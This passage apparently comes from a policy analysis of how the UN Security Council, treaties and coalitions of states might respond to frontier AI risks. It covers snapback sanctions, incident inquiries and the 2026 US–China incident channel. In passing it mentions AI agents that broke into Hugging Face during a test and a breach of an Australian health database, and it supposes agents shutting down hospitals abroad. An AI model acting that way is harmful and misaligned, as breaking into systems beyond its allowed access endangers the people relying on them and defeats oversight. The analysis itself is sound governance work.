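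A referral to the Security Council could meet the same resistance as the IAEA's over Iran in September 2026. The agency's findings would still stand if the Council deadlocked, so the treaty should let its members apply some penalties themselves. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, bars its parties from trading in them with countries that stay outside. An AI treaty could similarly bar trade in advanced chips and rented computing power. A few companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States make the chips or the machines that produce them, so a ban could hurt countries outside the treaty, but not if the United States refused to join.

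The Council could still do one thing that the treaty could not, which is to bind states that never signed.

Governments are slow even to start negotiating such treaties. The Stimson Center notes that UN experts in Geneva have discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade. Global Issues reported that in November 2026 about 100 countries tried and failed to open negotiations on a binding treaty.

### Penalties agreed in advance

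No government appears to have proposed a snapback for AI. In the Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025, scientists and former political leaders asked governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026, but they did not specify penalties.

In 2015 the Council already had sanctions on Iran that it could lift and threaten to restore. It has none on AI, so to use the same approach it would have to adopt new penalties and suspend them in the same resolution. These might include an embargo on advanced chips, a freeze on a developer's foreign assets, or a ban on buying its services. If a state complained of a serious violation, the Council would vote within thirty days on whether to keep the penalties suspended. They would take effect unless nine members voted to continue the suspension and no permanent member vetoed it.

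Under this rule a permanent member could make the complaint and then veto the suspension. The United States could therefore impose UN sanctions on China's AI industry by itself, and China could do the same to the American industry. Iran accepted a snapback in 2015 because it had no veto to give up and wanted relief from sanctions. Neither the United States nor China is in that position, and each would lose more than it gained by accepting a snapback.

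Two changes would make the idea easier to accept. The Council could let only an independent technical body start the process, which would stop frivolous complaints but requires that body to exist first. Or the penalties could apply only to states other than the United States and China, such as one that let a company train a model beyond limits the two had agreed. Washington and Beijing might like that, but they would still need other members' votes, and many of those members remember the complaint that resolution 1540 let countries with the weapons write rules for countries without them.

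By design, a deadlock would put the penalties into force, but states might not obey them. Russia and China still reject the sanctions that returned against Iran in 2025. A Russian refusal would weaken a chip embargo far less than a Chinese one, because Russia makes few advanced chips.

### A response to one grave incident

The Council could also wait for a disaster and respond only to that. Germany has argued that the Council can investigate cyber conflicts under Article 34. In the 2025 debate, Singapore said the Council could coordinate international responses to situations "turbo-charged and catalysed" by AI. Security Council Report suggests that willing members commit to calling meetings on significant cyber incidents. It also proposes closed informal dialogues with the governments concerned, so they can talk before anyone retaliates.

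If AI agents from a company in one country shut down hospitals in another, a resolution could start by finding a threat to the peace without blaming anyone, as the Council did over Ebola. It could then ask the Secretary-General to appoint investigators and oblige the company's home state to preserve the records of what the agents did and hand them over. Article 40 of the Charter also allows provisional measures, which could include suspending the system, to stop the situation from getting worse while the Council decides what to do.

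The company's home state might accept the finding and the investigators, but an order to hand over the company's internal records would be against its interests, because it would expose trade secrets and could support lawsuits. If that state were the United States or China, it could veto the order. The duty to abstain would not prevent a veto, because it does not apply to decisions under Chapter VII.

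Past requests for the Council to investigate single incidents have had mixed results. After a bomb killed Lebanon's former prime minister, Rafik Hariri, in 2005, the Council unanimously created an inquiry and later ordered Syria under Chapter VII to cooperate. In March 2023 Russia asked for an inquiry into the explosions that wrecked the Nord Stream gas pipelines in the Baltic Sea. The proposal failed because only Russia, China and Brazil voted for it, and the other twelve members abstained. The Hariri inquiry threatened no permanent member, whereas Russia had hinted that the United States was responsible for the Nord Stream explosions. Many members also thought the investigations already under way in Europe were enough.

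If the Council were deadlocked, the Secretary-General could keep raising the matter under Article 99, which lets him bring any threat to peace and security to its attention. The General Assembly could appoint its own investigators, as it did for Syria, but neither it nor the Secretary-General could force a company to hand over its files.

There is little legal groundwork for the Council to find that AI is a threat to the peace. The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* asks members to work out in advance how AI could amount to one, which would save time in an emergency. An AI agent can cross a border in seconds, whereas the Council adopted its Ebola resolution in September 2014, about six months after the first reports of the disease in West Africa.

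### Adding AI to existing mandates

The Center would rather bring AI into the Council's existing work, for example by having expert panels monitor violations that involve technology.

Some binding action on frontier AI needs no new resolution. States must already freeze the assets of people on the Council's Islamic State and Al-Qaida list and keep economic resources from reaching them. The Council has confirmed that this covers resources used for internet hosting and related services. A company that sold a listed person access to an AI model would probably already be in breach. A new resolution could remove the doubt and require states to make AI companies check their customers against the list, as shipping companies do now.

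No permanent member would lose much from this option if it dealt with terrorism. North Korea is different, because a stronger mandate to trace its use of AI might lead investigators to Russian or Chinese suppliers. If the Council deadlocked, the duty to freeze assets would continue, but any panel with a fixed term would still need a vote to be renewed.

Council members have resisted even mild wording on technology. According to Security Council Report, early drafts of the October 2024 presidential statement encouraged the Secretary-General to cover scientific advances in his reports on particular crises. They also mentioned expert advice, partnerships with scientists and anticipating the effects of new science. The adopted statement included none of this.

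Adding AI to these mandates would mainly affect terrorists, sanctioned governments and the companies that serve them. It would do little about a developer that loses control of its own system.

### Would an accident unite the permanent members?

A severe accident might change what the permanent members will accept. The Council responded to the attacks of September 2001 by adopting resolution 1373 within seventeen days. Chernobyl is a closer parallel to an AI accident because a permanent member was at fault. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly for almost three days after its reactor exploded in April 1986, by which time Swedish monitors had detected the fallout. Five months later, governments including the Soviet Union's adopted a convention that obliges states to notify others of a nuclear accident that could spread radiation across a border. They negotiated it at the IAEA, without the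 Council.

The Council's response to the downing of Flight MH17 shows the limits of such unity. In July 2014 a missile brought down the Malaysian airliner over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people on board. Four days later the Council unanimously demanded that armed groups give investigators access to the site. As the evidence increasingly pointed to a Russian-made missile and Russian-backed fighters, Malaysia proposed a tribunal. Eleven members voted for it in July 2015, but Russia vetoed it.

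The two cases suggest that a permanent member responsible for an accident may accept duties to notify and assist, but will protect itself from punishment. The Council could act more easily on Ebola because nobody had caused the outbreak. A frontier AI accident would usually involve a known developer in a known country, which would help investigators but also give that country's government a reason to obstruct them.

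Financial interests strengthen that reason. In the week when the Hugging Face and Australian incidents were before the Council, President Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026), which contrasts his position even with President Xi's. That month Trump also brought together AI executives to sign an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation, according to *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026). The incidents killed nobody, so they are weak evidence of how the United States would behave after a disaster, but they do show that embarrassment alone was not enough to change its position.

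### The US–China channel of September 2026

Three days after the Council's meeting on frontier AI, the United States and China announced the outcome of a summit in Washington. They agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to an Associated Press report (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. The one-page Chinese statement gave few details.

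The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the next senior-level round, on the technology's dangers and advantages, would take place by November, according to *US, China agree on AI incident channel amid push for 'Super Intelligence' dialogue* (2026). It also said Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

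The published terms do not define an incident, set a deadline for reporting one or oblige either side to answer. They mention no inspections or penalties. Third countries have no part in the channel, so it would not have helped Australia learn of the breach of its health database. In this respect the arrangement is weaker than the Chernobyl convention, which obliges a state to notify any country that might be harmed.

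It is still useful evidence of where the two governments' interests overlap. Each wants to know quickly whether strange activity in its networks is an accident or an attack, and each can tell the other without admitting inspectors. A resolution could welcome the channel and ask both governments to warn other affected states too. Washington might tolerate such a request, but a binding duty supervised by UN officials would bring back the objection to global governance.

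### The Secretary-General's deadline

On 23 November 2026, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres asked governments to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight. He wanted a shared understanding of new risks, independent evaluation of powerful systems, and openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reported that he suggested countries could begin by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic oversight requirements.

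He repeated much of this in the Security Council the next day, but did not ask it for a resolution.

In the same debate, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, supported the UN as the main channel for governing technology and warned against stretching the idea of national security to put up technological barriers, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). Xinhua's Chinese-language report adds that he wanted a governance framework and standards with broad agreement, and AI that always remains under human control. These positions are compatible with what Guterres asked for, but Fu is not reported to have mentioned independent oversight or a deadline.

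None of the other four permanent members is reported to have accepted the deadline or rejected it outright. Their September speeches are the best guide to their positions, and in those only France and the United Kingdom wanted stronger rules. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to press governments for nearly all of the year Guterres gave them.

### What needs no agreement among the five

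In March 2026 Security Council Report recommended an informal expert group on technology, peace and security, which one or more Council members could set up without a resolution if other members broadly supported it. Such a group first met on 18 November, according to Global Issues. The United Kingdom had begun a similar group on protecting civilians in 2009, and Germany and other members had begun one on climate in 2020.

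These groups do not negotiate texts. The one on civilians hears from UN agencies, mostly before the Council renews a peacekeeping mandate, so that members know what to ask for. Attendance is voluntary and the chair can circulate a summary without everyone's approval, so no single member can block the work. The group cannot bind anyone, but it could prepare the legal and technical material that members would need after an incident.

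Slovenia, Somalia and Mozambique have asked for regular monitoring or briefings on AI or scientific change. Members could arrange briefings among themselves. In 2021 Ireland, Kenya and Mexico pledged to prioritize women's role in peace and security during their successive presidencies of the Council. More than twenty current and former members, including permanent members, later joined them, although they kept the pledge unevenly. A similar pledge on AI would make the Council's attention to it depend less on which country presides. Members can also question companies in private, as Kenya did in October 2021 when it brought Facebook, TikTok and Twitter to a closed meeting on hate speech.

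The General Assembly can go further on rules and evidence. Its scientific panel warned in June 2026 that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", according to UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'*. The Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July and is due to meet again in 2027. Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026) describes a separate three-day exchange in June, the first UN meeting of its kind on military AI.

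The Assembly could also ask the International Court of Justice what legal duties states already have to one another when AI developed on their territory causes harm abroad. In 2023 it asked a similar question about climate change, and in 2025 the court answered that states have a legal duty to prevent significant harm to the environment. An opinion on AI would not be binding and might disappoint the states that sought it, but no permanent member could veto the request.

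Groups of willing states can make binding rules for themselves. The Center on International Cooperation sees such coalitions developing alongside the US–China deal and the UN's universal processes, and thinks the three might eventually come together at the UN. Participants at the Barbados summit called for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control and for shared regional pools of AI processors.

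A coalition with a large market can regulate companies outside its borders. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents if they offer those models in Europe. An American developer that wants European customers has to comply, whatever position its government takes in the Security Council. It is less clear how far this duty covers a model that a company is still testing, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test.
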